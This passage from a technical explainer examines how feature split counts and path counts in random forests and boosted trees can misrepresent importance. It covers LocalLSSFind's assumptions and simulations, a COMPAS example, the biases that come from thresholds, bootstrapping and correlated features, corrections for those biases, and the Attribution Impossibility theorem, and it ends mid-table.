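4. Return the remaining groups with $P_S(x) \ge 1 - \eta_P$.

In the two-feature example, an input with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 0.3 satisfies the rule. It passes X₁− and X₂− in every tree, so the algorithm returns the pair. An input with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 0.9 doesn't satisfy the rule, and the pair X₁− X₂− is on none of its paths, so the algorithm returns nothing, even though X₂+ is on all of its paths and is why the outcome is 0. A person who asks why they were *not* given a high score may therefore get no explanation, much like the email with no link in the spam filter.

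The consistency theorem of Vuk and colleagues covers any input that does not lie exactly on a threshold. Let $\hat{R}(x)$ be the algorithm's output and $R(x)$ the set of rules that $x$ satisfies, up to the maximum size. (Single-feature rules again take the sign that matches $x$.) Under the assumptions below, and with small enough values of $\epsilon$, $\eta_D$ and $\eta_P$,

$$\Pr\big(\hat{R}(x) = R(x)\big) \to 1 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty,$$

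where $n$ is the number of training examples. With enough data, the algorithm almost certainly returns every rule that applies to the input and nothing else.

The coin-toss argument covers step 2. Step 4 depends on the trees' thresholds for signal features, which settle close to the true ones as the data grow. An input that satisfies a rule then takes the rule's branch at each of these splits, and its path continues until the tree has tested the whole rule, so $P_S(x)$ approaches 1. If the input fails a condition, its path either takes the wrong branch there or never tests that feature. In both cases the path lacks the complete group, so $P_S(x)$ approaches 0.

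Single features separate less clearly than groups. For example, the input with X₁ = 0.2 and X₂ = 0.9 passes X₁− in half of the trees, even though the only rule containing X₁ does not hold. Vuk and colleagues' second theorem, for a version that returns single signed features, requires a tighter limit on $\eta_P$.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the features are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Behr and colleagues show that any independent features with continuous distributions will do, because trees use only the order of a feature's values. This still excludes yes/no features, so the result doesn't cover the spam filter or most text classification. Independence is a stronger requirement, and age and blood pressure in the patient example would violate it. In simulations, LSSFind did reasonably well when correlations were close to zero but got worse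 as they grew.

No feature may belong to two rules, because when rules overlap, different sets of rules can describe the same outcome. Take an outcome that is 1 when two proteins are both scarce or both plentiful, and 0 otherwise. It equals the sum of the rules "both low" and "both high". It also equals 1 minus the sum of the rules "first low, second high" and "first high, second low". The two descriptions contain different signed groups but give the same average outcome for every input, so no amount of data could show which is right. Both name the same two proteins, so only the signs are ambiguous.

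The number of signal features must stay fixed as the data grow, although the number of noise features can be very large. A path in a deep tree typically has a length proportional to the logarithm of $n$, which is too short to test hundreds of weak features. Large rules are also hard to find, because the probability that a random path includes a rule of ten features is at most 1 in 1,024. Behr and colleagues therefore conclude that both the examples and the trees must number far more than $2^s$.

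The proof also assumes that the forest's trees grow deep, that each split leaves a reasonable share of the feature space on both sides, and that every tree uses the full training set. The last assumption rules out the usual resampling, mostly to simplify the proof. Requiring variance as the impurity measure is also a mild restriction, because with two classes coded as 0 and 1, Gini impurity is exactly twice the variance, so both measures choose the same splits. The proof does not cover boosted trees, because it relies on the trees being independent draws.

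The method can fail if each node has too many or too few candidate features. In the two-feature example, if X₁ had a slight advantage and every node could choose between both features, all trees would start with X₁. The rescaled score of X₁− would rise from 0.75 to 1, and it would be mistaken for a rule of its own. Step 3 would then remove the true pair because it contains X₁−. With too few candidates, a tree can run out of examples before it has tested the signal features. The theorem requires the number of candidates to be a fixed share of all features, and Behr and colleagues find that about half is best when most features are noise. The common default for classification, the square root of the number of features, does not meet this requirement. With 10,000 features, it gives 100 candidates, whereas half would be 5,000.

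Finally, "small enough" hides some extreme numbers. Let $q$ be the total number of signal features and $C$ a constant below 0.5 that depends on the share of candidates. The theorem requires

$$2^q\, b(\epsilon) < \eta_D < \tfrac{1}{2} C^q \quad \text{and} \quad b(\epsilon) < \eta_P < 1,$$

where

$$b(\epsilon) = \left(\frac{4\epsilon}{\beta_{\min}^2\, c_{\min}^{\,2m-1}}\right)^{C^{2q}/\ln(1/c_{\min})}.$$

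Here $\beta_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the size of the rules' coefficients, $c_{\min}$ is a lower bound on the distance of the thresholds from 0 and 1, and $m$ is the number of features in the largest rule. With 20 features, ten candidates per node and a single rule with two features, each with a threshold of 0.71 and a coefficient of 1, the largest permitted $C$ is 4/9, so $\eta_D$ has to be below 0.099, which is easy to arrange. But $\epsilon$ has to be below $10^{-50}$, and no realistic data set could distinguish an impurity decrease that small from noise. These are worst-case bounds, and the method may work well outside them, but the theorem doesn't cover the settings that people actually use. The evidence for those has to come from simulations.

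### Simulations

Vuk and colleagues generated data from the threshold-rule model with 20 independent, uniform features. They used one or two rules, each with two, three or four features, and chose thresholds so that each rule held for about half of the inputs. They varied the noise, trained forests of 500 trees on 1,000 or 10,000 examples, and applied the method to 100 new test points. They set $\epsilon$, $\eta_D$ and $\eta_P$ to 0.01 without tuning.

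To compare rankings, they scored each group by the product $2^s D(S)\, P_S(x)$, and also by $D(S)$ alone, which ignores the test point. They then checked whether the ten highest-scoring groups included every rule that the test point satisfied, leaving out test points that satisfied none. The number of possible groups ran from about 100,000 to nearly a billion. With two rules, and noise as strong as the signal, the success rates were:

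| Examples | Features per rule | $D(S)$ alone | With path prevalence | TreeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 41% | 62% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 16% | 13% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 3 | 99% | 99% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 58% | 70% | 0% |

Path prevalence helps most in the middle of the range, for instance with three-feature rules and 1,000 examples. With four-feature rules and the same number of examples, it makes the ranking worse. A path long enough to include four particular features passes through small nodes, and few training examples share it with the test point, so the local measure rests on much less data than the global one. Even with 10,000 examples, the results for four-feature rules are mixed. The correct groups made the top ten more often, but a score that also rewards a high place within the top ten fell from 0.36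 to 0.32.

Ranking in the top ten is also much easier than the exact recovery in the theorem. Behr and colleagues had run similar simulations for LSSFind with 1,000 examples and 100 trees, and gave credit only for groups with exactly the right features and signs. LSSFind almost always found the rule when there was only one, and it mostly found two rules with two features each. With two rules of three or four features, its score was close to zero. They also compared it with signed iterative random forests, an older method, which did better on complex models when they gave partial credit for finding the right features. LSSFind did better under the strict score.

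The last column of the table shows results for TreeSHAP, which calculates Shapley values for tree models, in a version that also scores groups of features. Its best result was 21 per cent, with one rule of three features, 10,000 examples and little noise. With two rules it never got above 1.3 per cent, even though it only had to find the right features, not their signs.

The simulations are good evidence that path counts can find threshold rules, but weaker evidence that they are better than Shapley values. The test data follow the model that LocalLSSFind assumes, and a "correct" answer means a rule in that model. Shapley values divide up a prediction, which is a different task, and a method can do that properly without ranking the rules highest. Some of the TreeSHAP figures are also suspiciously low. There are 1,350 groups of up to three features when signs don't matter, so a random order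 would place a given pair in the top ten about 0.7 per cent of the time. For a single rule with two features and 10,000 examples, TreeSHAP's success rate was between 0.06 and 0.5 per cent. If it ranked the same range of group sizes as LocalLSSFind did, it performed worse than chance on a very simple rule. This suggests that the low figures come partly from comparing scores across groups of different sizes, and not just from Shapley values being insensitive to rules.

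### Two people with the same predicted risk

Vuk and colleagues also tried the method on real data about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The data cover 3,373 people from Broward County, Florida. The forest predicted whether COMPAS gave a person a high or low score for violent reoffending. Its features were age, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a felony, ethnicity and gender. In cross-validation, the forest had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

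Two of these people, both facing felony charges, had the same predicted probability of a high score, 84 per cent. One was a white man aged 23 with four prior offences, and the other a black woman aged 35 with thirteen. The woman's high number of prior offences stood out on its own, and her ethnicity also scored high compared with other people's. For the man, young age and a high number of prior offences stood out as a group. Four is not many in this data set, so it makes sense that his prior offences would count heavily only in combination with his age.

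The prediction alone could not have shown this difference, which someone contesting a score would need to know about. But nobody knows the true rules here, so the two accounts can't be checked against them as they can in the simulations. The data also break several assumptions of the theorem. Three of the five features have only two values, and a person's number of prior offences is not independent of age. The proof therefore gives no reason to think the method found the right groups, though it may have.

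### Finding a rule and measuring its effect

Even when every assumption holds, the theorem concerns only which rules generated the data, not how large their effects are. In a model with two single-feature rules, one might add 0.5 to the outcome and the other 0.005. If $\epsilon$ is small enough to keep splits on the weaker feature, both rules get a rescaled score close to 1, and each appears on nearly every path of an input that satisfies it, even though the first moves the prediction a hundred times as far as the second. Behr and colleagues regard this as a strength, because a biologist may care more about which genes interact than about the size of the effect. But an applicant who wants to know what would have changed a decision mainly needs to know the size of each effect.

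The rules also describe the data rather than the forest trained on it. A forest grown from limited data may have picked up a pattern that exists only in its training examples, and its output for some inputs may depend on that pattern. A method that recovers the true rules would leave the pattern out, which suits a scientist but doesn't help anyone trying to find out why this particular model made a mistake.

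## Why irrelevant or minor features can be counted often

Using a count as an explanation assumes that trees choose a feature often because it matters. Konukoglu and Ganz (2014) explain the reasoning in *Approximate False Positive Rate Control in Selection Frequency for Random Forest*. A feature related to the outcome should give better splits than an unrelated one, so the algorithm should pick it more often. This holds when all else is equal, but a feature's count also depends on how many thresholds it offers, the shape of its effect and how long the trees keep growing. Any of these can produce a high count for a feature with little or no relation to the outcome.

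### More thresholds give more chances to win

Suppose two features are pure noise. One is a yes/no feature with one possible threshold, and the other takes ten values, so it has nine possible thresholds. The algorithm scores all ten splits and keeps the best. If the scores were independent draws from the same distribution, each split would be equally likely to score highest, and the algorithm would choose the feature with nine thresholds nine times in ten.

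Real thresholds on one feature are not independent. A threshold at the median and one at the 60th percentile put 90 per cent of the examples on the same side, so a chance pattern that raises the impurity decrease of one usually raises that of the other. In a large sample of noise, the two impurity decreases have a correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.01 for thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles. Nine thresholds therefore give a feature fewer than nine separate chances, so its real advantage is smaller than nine in ten.

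Li and Melikechi (2026), in *Just add noise*, compared continuous features, which have $n-1$ thresholds when $n$ examples reach a node, with features that have a fixed number of categories. They proved that if every feature is noise, the probability that the root splits on a continuous one tends to 1 as $n$ grows. The impurity decrease of the best categorical split, multiplied by $n$, stays about the same size as $n$ grows, while that of the best continuous split grows without limit. The growth is very slow, roughly like log log $n$, which goes from 1.9 to 2.6 as $n$ rises from a thousand to a million. If the thresholds were independent, it would follow log $n$, which goes from 6.9 to 13.8 over the same range.

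The proof also shows that the winning threshold tends to cut off a share of the examples that shrinks towards zero. If such a split is at the root, every input passes through it, so the noise feature is on every path in that tree even though the split separates only a few examples.

A feature with unordered categories has even more possible splits when the software tries every way of dividing the categories into two groups. Four categories can be divided in 7 ways, ten in 511 and twenty in 524,287.

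Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues measured the effect in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*. They simulated 1,000 data sets of 120 cases, with a yes/no outcome and five features. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories. When all five were noise, their split counts should have been about equal, but standard random forests clearly favoured the features with more categories. They then made the two-category feature strongly informative, with the outcome occurring in 30 per cent of cases in one category and 70 per cent in the other. Its split count still didn't stand out from those of the noise features. Impurity decrease was even more biased, so weighting each split by its impurity decrease doesn't remove the bias. The bias also affects path counts, because the favoured features tend to be closer to the root, where more inputs reach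 them.

### What bootstrap sampling adds

Part of the bias remained when Strobl and colleagues switched to a kind of tree that doesn't favour features with many thresholds. They traced it to bootstrapping, which draws each tree's training set with replacement. In any finite sample, unrelated features show slight chance associations with the outcome, and repeating some cases while leaving out others exaggerates these associations. The exaggeration is worst for features with many categories. With 120 cases and 20 categories, each category has six cases on average, and leaving out two of them or drawing three twice can change the category's share of positive outcomes a lot.

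The chi-squared test is a standard test for association between categorical variables. In a large sample, bootstrapping doubles the test's average statistic for a feature unrelated to the outcome. With a yes/no outcome, a test at the 5 per cent level then gives a false positive about 17 per cent of the time for a feature with two categories, and about 72 per cent of the time for one with twenty. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the bootstrap sample grows along with the original.

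Strobl and colleagues' remedy therefore combines the unbiased trees with smaller training sets (63.2 per cent of the cases) drawn without replacement. With both changes, the noise features had equally low counts and the informative feature stood out. The standard forest's splits on noise had distorted its counts and also made its predictions less accurate. In the simulation with the strong effect, the remedy reduced the error rate from 40 to 34 per cent, where 30 per cent was the best possible.

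### A smooth effect takes many splits

A feature that matters only a little can also get an inflated count. Suppose a score equals $x + 2b$, where $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $b$ is 0 or 1 by a fair coin toss. The variance of $x$ is 1/12 and the variance of $2b$ is 1, so $b$ explains 12 times as much of the variation in the score.

A greedy tree splits on $b$ first. After that, $b$ is constant within each branch, and only $x$ is left to split on. A tree can only approximate a slope by steps, and cutting $x$ into eight equal steps takes seven splits in each branch, arranged in three levels. The finished tree gives:

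| Measure | $b$ | $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 1 | 0.083 |
| Split count | 1 | 14 |
| Tests on each path | 1 | 3 |
| First appearances on each path | 1 | 1 |
| Total impurity decrease | 1 | 0.082 |

Counting only first appearances produces a tie, which is much better than 14 to 1 in favour of the minor feature, $x$, but still far from 12 to 1 in favour of $b$. The count for $x$ also depends on when the tree stops growing. With 64 steps in each branch, $x$ would have 126 splits and six tests on each path, while $b$ would still have one split and one test on each path.

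Impurity decrease is almost exactly right in this example, but only because the score contains no noise. Li and Melikechi also analyzed fully grown trees with noise. Such a tree splits only once, near the top, on a yes/no feature with a large enough effect, and that feature gets credit for the variance it explains. After that, the tree can split only on the continuous feature, which gets credit for its own effect plus all of the noise. If we add noise with a variance of 1 to the score above, the impurity decrease of $b$ stays at 1 while that of $x$ rises to 1.083, so the minor feature ranks first.

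### Splitting on noise

A fully grown tree keeps splitting long after it has captured the real pattern. Zhou and Hooker (2020), in *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods*, simulated 1,000 examples with ten features, only one of which was informative. This yes/no feature moved the probability of the positive class from 45 to 55 per cent. In forests whose trees had at most three levels of splits, its average rank by impurity decrease was 4.1 out of ten. With ten levels, it ranked last in all 100 repetitions. A path can usefully test a yes/no feature only once, so on a path of ten tests, at least nine are on noise features.

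In a forest, choosing candidate features at random can add splits on irrelevant features, because a tree whose candidates at a node are all noise has to split on noise or stop. With 1,000 features, two of them informative, and 32 candidates per node (about the square root of the number of features, the usual choice), 94 per cent of the draws contain neither informative feature. Milletich, Downes and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection*, ran simulations with 250 examples and up to 1,000 features, of which between one and ten were informative. Averaged over the classification settings, an ordinary random forest used an informative feature in only 8 per cent of its splits. Their own forests, which test a feature for association before splitting on it, did so in 33 per cent of splits with restricted candidates and 92 per cent with every feature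 available.

A count over the whole forest can still tell informative features from noise when only a low percentage of splits use informative features. With two informative features out of 1,000, Milletich and colleagues' restricted forest used informative features in 9 per cent of its splits. That is an average of 4.5 per cent for each informative feature and 0.09 per cent for each noise feature. Path frequency for one input keeps most of this advantage because it averages over many trees. But most of the tests on the path through a single tree will probably be on noise, so a person who reads them as a list of reasons will be misled.

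Boosted trees also fit noise. In *Comparing interpretability and explainability for feature selection*, Dunn, Mingardi and Zhuo (2021) generated noisy outcomes from a tree that used three of six features, then measured the importance different methods gave the other three. With 5,000 examples, single trees, pruned to remove splits that didn't improve predictions enough, gave each irrelevant feature about 0.04 per cent of the total importance. For the same XGBoost model, XGBoost's own importance scores gave each about 3 per cent, and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, gave each about 11 per cent.

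Dunn and colleagues conclude that XGBoost, with or without SHAP, is a poor tool for selecting features. That seems right if the aim is to learn about the data, but a high score or count for a noise feature can still correctly describe a model that has learned noise. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) lowers the scores of features whose importance is unstable. This reduces the bias toward uninformative features with many values but doesn't remove it.

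### Subtracting what chance would produce

One way to correct a count is to find out how often trees would choose each feature if nothing were related to the outcome. Michaelson, Alberts and colleagues (2010), in *Data-driven assessment of eQTL mapping methods*, did this when they searched for genetic markers that affect how active a gene is. They kept the real markers but replaced the outcome with random numbers, and grew 500 forests of ten trees, with fresh random numbers for each forest. This gave 5,000 trees, as many as in the real forest. If $C_j$ is a marker's split count in the real forest and $C_j^{0}$ its count in the random-outcome trees, the corrected count is

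$$C_j - \left(C_j^{0} - \bar{C}^{0}\right),$$

where $\bar{C}^{0}$ is the average of $C_j^{0}$ over all markers. A marker that trees choose more often than average when there is nothing to find loses the excess.

All the markers had two possible values, so each had only one threshold. The bias that Michaelson and colleagues wanted to remove came from correlations between markers. The method would also work for features with different numbers of thresholds, since any advantage a feature has under random outcomes shows up in $C_j^{0}$. It is less suited to the $x + 2b$ example, where $x$ collects splits because its effect is smooth. Random outcomes remove that effect, so $C_j^{0}$ doesn't include the splits it causes.

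In tests on mouse and yeast data, the corrected counts agreed better with known biological pathways than did impurity decrease or permutation importance (the drop in accuracy when a feature's values are shuffled). Michaelson and colleagues reported only corrected counts, so it's unclear how much the correction contributed. They think the deep splits explain the better agreement. When they simulated a trait with two strong and six weak markers, counts ranked the weak markers in the top 1 per cent 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for permutation importance. Some splits near the leaves therefore reflect real but small effects, which a user may miss by stopping the trees early or ignoring weak splits.

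Subtraction gives a fairer ranking but no cut-off. Konukoglu and Ganz supply one with a simple model of chance. They assume that if no feature is related to the outcome, each of the $F$ features is equally likely to win at every node. In a forest with $N$ splits, the split count of a feature then has a binomial distribution:

$$\Pr(C_j = k) = \binom{N}{k}\left(\frac{1}{F}\right)^{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{F}\right)^{N-k}.$$

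If all 2,000 features are noise and there are 4,000 splits, the average count is 2 per feature. Each feature has a 1.7 per cent chance of being counted six or more times and a 0.45 per cent chance of being counted seven or more times. A user who wants a false-positive rate of at most 1 per cent would therefore keep features with at least seven splits, and should still expect to keep about nine noise features.

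The alternative is to shuffle the outcome many times, grow a new forest each time and see how often a feature's shuffled counts exceed its real count. Konukoglu and Ganz compared the two methods with a target false-positive rate of 1 per cent. With 100 examples and 5,000 features, all noise, the false-positive rate was 1.5 per cent with their model and 0.7 per cent with shuffling. When 2 per cent of the features were relevant, both rates were well below the target, and the model missed 19 per cent of the relevant features, compared with 28 per cent for shuffling. With 250 examples, growing the 250 shuffled forests took 22 hours on one processor, while the model's formula takes about a second.

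The test's weak point is its assumption that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be chosen at a node. This is reasonable for the simulated features, which were all continuous, but it fails when some features have more thresholds than others. Konukoglu and Ganz suggest combining the model with unbiased trees in that case. The assumption also fails when a noise feature is correlated by chance with the outcome in the training data, and growing more trees then makes the test worse. Suppose such a correlation makes a noise feature 1.5 times as likely as average to be chosen at a node. In the forest with 4,000 splits, it passes the cut-off about 3 per cent of the time. With ten times as many trees the figure is 38 per cent, and with a hundred times as many it is close to 100. Konukoglu and Ganz saw more false positives in larger forests. Shuffling is safer here because each shuffled data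 set has its own chance correlations.

Other methods add noise features to the data alongside the real ones. *When Features Beat Noise* (2025) compares a feature with added noise features over repeated runs. If the feature is also noise, it should beat the best of $l$ added ones with probability $1/(l+1)$, because each of the $l+1$ features is equally likely to score highest. This gives a test with a controlled false-positive rate, provided the added noise resembles the feature. A yes/no feature, for example, would lose too often to continuous noise, because it has only one threshold and continuous noise has many.

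Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, ensure the resemblance by shuffling the features themselves. At each node, the candidates come from a pool that contains every feature and a shuffled copy of it. The method subtracts the impurity decreases of splits on the copy from those of splits on the feature, so a noise feature should score about zero however many categories it has. On a data set with 380,157 genetic markers, this took 9 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for ordinary impurity decrease and 6 hours for permutation importance. One could subtract split counts in the same way. But the trees then contain splits on shuffled data, which can make them less accurate, so Nembrini and colleagues advise growing a separate forest for the predictions. That is fine for finding relevant features, but someone who wants to explain a prediction would be counting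 splits in a different forest from the one that made it.

### Changing how trees choose splits

Strobl and colleagues recommend conditional inference trees, which choose a feature first and then a split, whereas ordinary trees choose both together. At each node, the algorithm tests every candidate feature for an association with the outcome, using p-values that account for the number of categories. If no p-value is small enough, the node becomes a leaf. Otherwise, the algorithm picks the feature with the smallest p-value and finds the best split on it. Choosing the feature first removes the advantage of having many thresholds, and the stopping rule limits growth on noise.

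Counts from such trees can be useful. Milletich and colleagues ranked features with their own version of these forests, trained other models on the top-ranked features, and measured how well those models predicted. Ranking by split counts instead of impurity decrease lowered balanced accuracy by an average of 0.003 across 23 classification data sets. Across eight regression data sets, the share of variance explained fell by 0.022. Neither difference was clearly distinguishable from zero. But unbiased selection doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. On simulated classification data, the top feature in the impurity ranking was informative only 64 per cent of the time, which put the method 12th out of 17.

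Li and Melikechi's remedy is much simpler. They add a tiny random number, between −0.0001 and 0.0001, to every value of a categorical feature before training. Every feature then has as many thresholds as a continuous one, and the original categories remain easy to tell apart. They tested this on simulated data with 25 continuous and 25 yes/no features, five of each informative, and on data from 306 bladder cancer patients. In the cancer data, one of the 425 features was the stage of the disease, which doctors know to be a strong predictor of survival. The first column of figures gives the probability that an informative feature ranks above a noise feature, for independent features with linear effects:

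| Method | Simulated data | Median rank of cancer stage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard random forest | 0.80 | 36 |
| Forest with added noise | 0.94 | 1 |
| Zhou and Hooker's held-out correction | 0.92 | 2.5 |
| Conditional inference forest | 0.92 | 40.5 |

The added noise had almost no effect on prediction errors in 51 other data sets. It didn't improve the simulated rankings from XGBoost, however.

These results are for importance scores, and the trick is a poor fit for path counts because it evens out the ranking by putting meaningless tests on the paths. It lets a tree keep splitting a yes/no feature after it has already separated yes from no. This gives yes/no features an equal chance to collect splits on noise, but it doesn't stop trees from making such splits. For example, a message that contains a link might pass the tests "link > 0.5" and then "link > 1.00003", and the second test depends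 only on the number that the analyst added.

### Checking splits against held-out data

Zhou and Hooker approach the problem as a case of overfitting. The algorithm picks a split because it looks good on the training data, so the same data will overstate its value. In a bagged forest, the examples that a tree didn't train on can serve as a check. For classification, Zhou and Hooker replace the Gini impurity of a node with

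$$H' = 1 - \sum_k p_k\, p'_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the share of class $k$ among the training examples at the node and $p'_k$ its share among the held-out examples there.

Suppose a node is evenly divided between two classes, and a split on a noise feature produces two equal branches with class shares of 70 to 30 and 30 to 70 in the training data. The ordinary impurity decrease is 0.08. If the held-out examples are evenly divided in both branches, the corrected decrease is 0. If they happen to lean the other way, 40 to 60 and 60 to 40, it is −0.04. On average, the positive and negative values for a noise feature cancel out.

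In the simulation with one informative feature out of ten, this raised the feature's average rank from last place to 1.7 in the deep trees. Zhou and Hooker also added a column of random numbers to census income data. Ordinary impurity decrease ranked the random column third of 14 features, while its corrected score was close to zero. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) develops a similar correction for boosted trees, using a separate validation set.

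The cancelling works only for sums, because counts have no negative values. If an analyst counted only the splits that also reduce impurity on held-out data, roughly half of the splits on noise features would still be counted by chance, and the rest would add zero instead of offsetting them. This check can reduce the noise in a path count, but the analyst still needs a chance baseline to judge what remains.

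## How correlated features divide or capture the counts

A feature's count also depends on which other features are in the data. If two features carry nearly the same information, a tree can split on either with little effect on its predictions. In a random forest, the splits tend to be spread across both features, which can make an important signal look minor. In boosted trees, most of the splits can fall on one feature, making the other look irrelevant.

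### Sharing the splits in a random forest

Suppose a spam filter is a forest of 100 trees. For one message, the test for a link is on the path in 90 trees and the test for the word "free" is on the path in 60. The analyst then adds a yes/no column for whether the message contains "http", which matches the link column in every training example, and retrains the forest. Wherever the link column would have given the best split, the two columns now tie, and the algorithm picks one at random. Once a path has tested one, testing the other gives no new information. Each column therefore appears on about 45 paths, and "free" becomes the most frequent feature, although the forest still classifies emails in much the same way. With ten identical columns, each would appear on about nine paths.

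XGBoost's guide *Understand your dataset with XGBoost* describes the same dilution for two perfectly correlated features. The thesis *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) concludes more generally that if two groups of features are equally informative, the features in the larger group get lower scores. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a variable correlated with many others can get an importance near zero.

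The count can fall by less than half. If the signal were numerical and each of the 90 paths tested it three times, choosing either copy with equal probability each time, a given copy would appear at least once on about 79 of them. Choosing candidate features at random also reduces the drop. With ten features and three candidates per node, the original feature is available at 30 per cent of nodes. After the analyst adds a copy, at least one of the two is available at 49 per cent. If the tree splits on the signal whenever it is available, it uses each copy at about 25 per cent of nodes, compared with the 15 per cent expected from halving the original share.

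Correlation can also add splits. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, found that trees select correlated features more often, whereas Nicodemus and Malley found that they select uncorrelated ones more often. According to *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, the first finding concerns early splits and the second concerns all splits together. Near the root, a feature with no effect of its own can look useful because it is correlated with one that has an effect. After a split on either, the other has less to add, so more of the later splits use uncorrelated features. Because path frequency gives more weight to early splits, it is probably more likely than the split count to overrate correlated features.

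In some cases a noise feature can beat the real ones. Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, simulated an outcome equal to X₁ + X₂ plus random noise, with three further features that had no effect. X₁ and X₂ had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and every other pair had a correlation of 0.8. A random forest gave the three noise features higher importance than X₁ or X₂. The arithmetic explains why. All the features have variance 1, and so does the random noise, so the outcome has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 = 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Its correlation with X₁ is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, but its correlation with each noise feature is (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.80. A noise feature that resembles both causes is a better single predictor than either cause, so a greedy algorithm has good reason to split on it first. (LocalLSSFind's guarantee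 avoids such cases by assuming independent features.)

### Capturing the splits in boosted trees

In boosting, an early choice of feature can affect all the later trees. According to XGBoost's guide, all the importance should go to one of two perfectly correlated features, though in reality it is not always that simple. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proposes a mechanism. If features A and B are nearly identical, the first tree might split on A because of a tiny numerical advantage. This removes part of the signal they share, so both become less useful to later trees. According to the paper, the remaining error slightly favours A, so later trees tend to split on A again and its lead grows.

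To test this, they simulated groups of five equally important features with a correlation of 0.9 within each group, and measured importance with SHAP. As they added trees to a single XGBoost model, the top feature's share of its group's importance kept rising. When they spread the same number of trees over independently trained models and averaged the results, the share stayed flat.

They also repeated the training 50 times on fresh data and measured how well the importance rankings agreed. At a correlation of 0.9, the average rank correlation between runs was 0.938 for one large model with about 15,000 trees, 0.958 for the best of 30 tuned models, and 0.977 for an average over 30 models with different seeds. But the large model is an imperfect test of the mechanism, because its rankings were already the least stable when the features were uncorrelated (0.955, against at least 0.972 for the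 others) and its predictions were worse.

On real data, changing the random seed can reverse the order of two features. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, the same three researchers trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours. Two of the features, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", have a correlation of 0.98, and their order by SHAP importance had a flip rate of 48 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random ordering. Part of the instability came from using different training and test data for each seed. Of all feature pairs, 37 per cent had a flip rate above 10 per cent, compared with 23 per cent when the data were fixed.

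Such flips matter if a lender has to give reasons for refusing an applicant. In a simulation with five correlated income features, the main reason given to 43 per cent of rejected applicants depended on which of 25 models produced the explanation.

Other measures of importance have the same problem. In a comparison on the tumour data, 41 per cent of pairs were unstable with SHAP and 91 per cent with permutation importance. In simulations in *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025), where importance is measured by leaving a feature out, an informative feature loses importance when a strongly correlated feature can replace it. Forests also vary between seeds. *Local MDI+* (2025) compares five retrained forests per data set by counting how many different features reach the top of an input's ranking. Its own measure produced the fewest, so the choice of measure can reduce the variation.

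### Faithful, stable and complete rankings

The main theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* is about ranking features by an importance score, which could be a split count. It uses three definitions:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts A above B whenever the model's score for A is higher.
- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
- A ranking is complete if, for every two features, it puts one above the other.

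The theorem has one premise: for any two features in a correlated group, there is a model *f* that gives A the higher score and a model *g* that gives B the higher score. No ranking can then have all three properties. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a ranking is faithful, stable and complete.
2. Because it is complete, it puts A above B or B above A. Say it puts A above B. (In the other case, swap *f* and *g* below.)
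3. Because it is stable, it also puts A above B for *g*.
4. Because it is faithful and *g* gives B the higher score, it must put B above A for *g*.
5. It cannot do both, so no such ranking exists.

The proof does not use correlation, which affects only whether the premise holds. The premise, as written, does not require *f* and *g* to be accurate, but the theorem matters in practice only if both are good enough that somebody might use either one.

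XGBoost is deterministic when every tree uses all the rows and columns, so changing only the random seed doesn't change the feature ranking, and 50 seeds all gave the same one. New data or different settings could still change the order.

For their order to flip, the two features must also be similarly important. In Lending Club data, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much to the predictions, and their order never flipped. It is unclear how large a difference in importance is enough to prevent flips. At a correlation of 0.9, with effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the flip rate is 48 per cent in one of the paper's experiments and 0 in another.

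But the premise often holds in practice. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets, and in 68 per cent of the data sets at least one correlated pair had a flip rate above 10 per cent.

A count can still accurately describe the model it comes from. Someone who only wants to describe one fixed model can have a faithful and complete ranking by giving up stability. But the theorem means that this ranking can't be assumed to hold for every model that the same data could have produced.

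### Predicted and measured imbalance

Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and it needs no assumption beyond the premise. They also used Lean to derive formulas for how unequal the scores become, but these formulas depend on assumed split counts. Only measurements can show whether real boosted trees have those counts.

The assumed counts come from a short argument about two features, A and B, with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. Suppose the first tree splits on A. The part of B that A doesn't predict is $B - \rho A$, which has variance $1 - \rho^2$. The argument then assumes that later trees choose A and B in the proportion 1 to $1 - \rho^2$. Over $T$ splits on the pair, this gives

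$$n_A = \frac{T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad n_B = \frac{(1-\rho^2)\,T}{2-\rho^2}, \qquad \frac{n_A}{n_B} = \frac{1}{1-\rho^2}.$$

As the correlation approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit. But the argument subtracts what A has explained only from B's signal. It leaves A's signal unchanged, even though the trees have already fitted that signal too.

The researchers measured the ratio in XGBoost models with 100 trees, trained on simulated data with two groups of five features:

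| Correlation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
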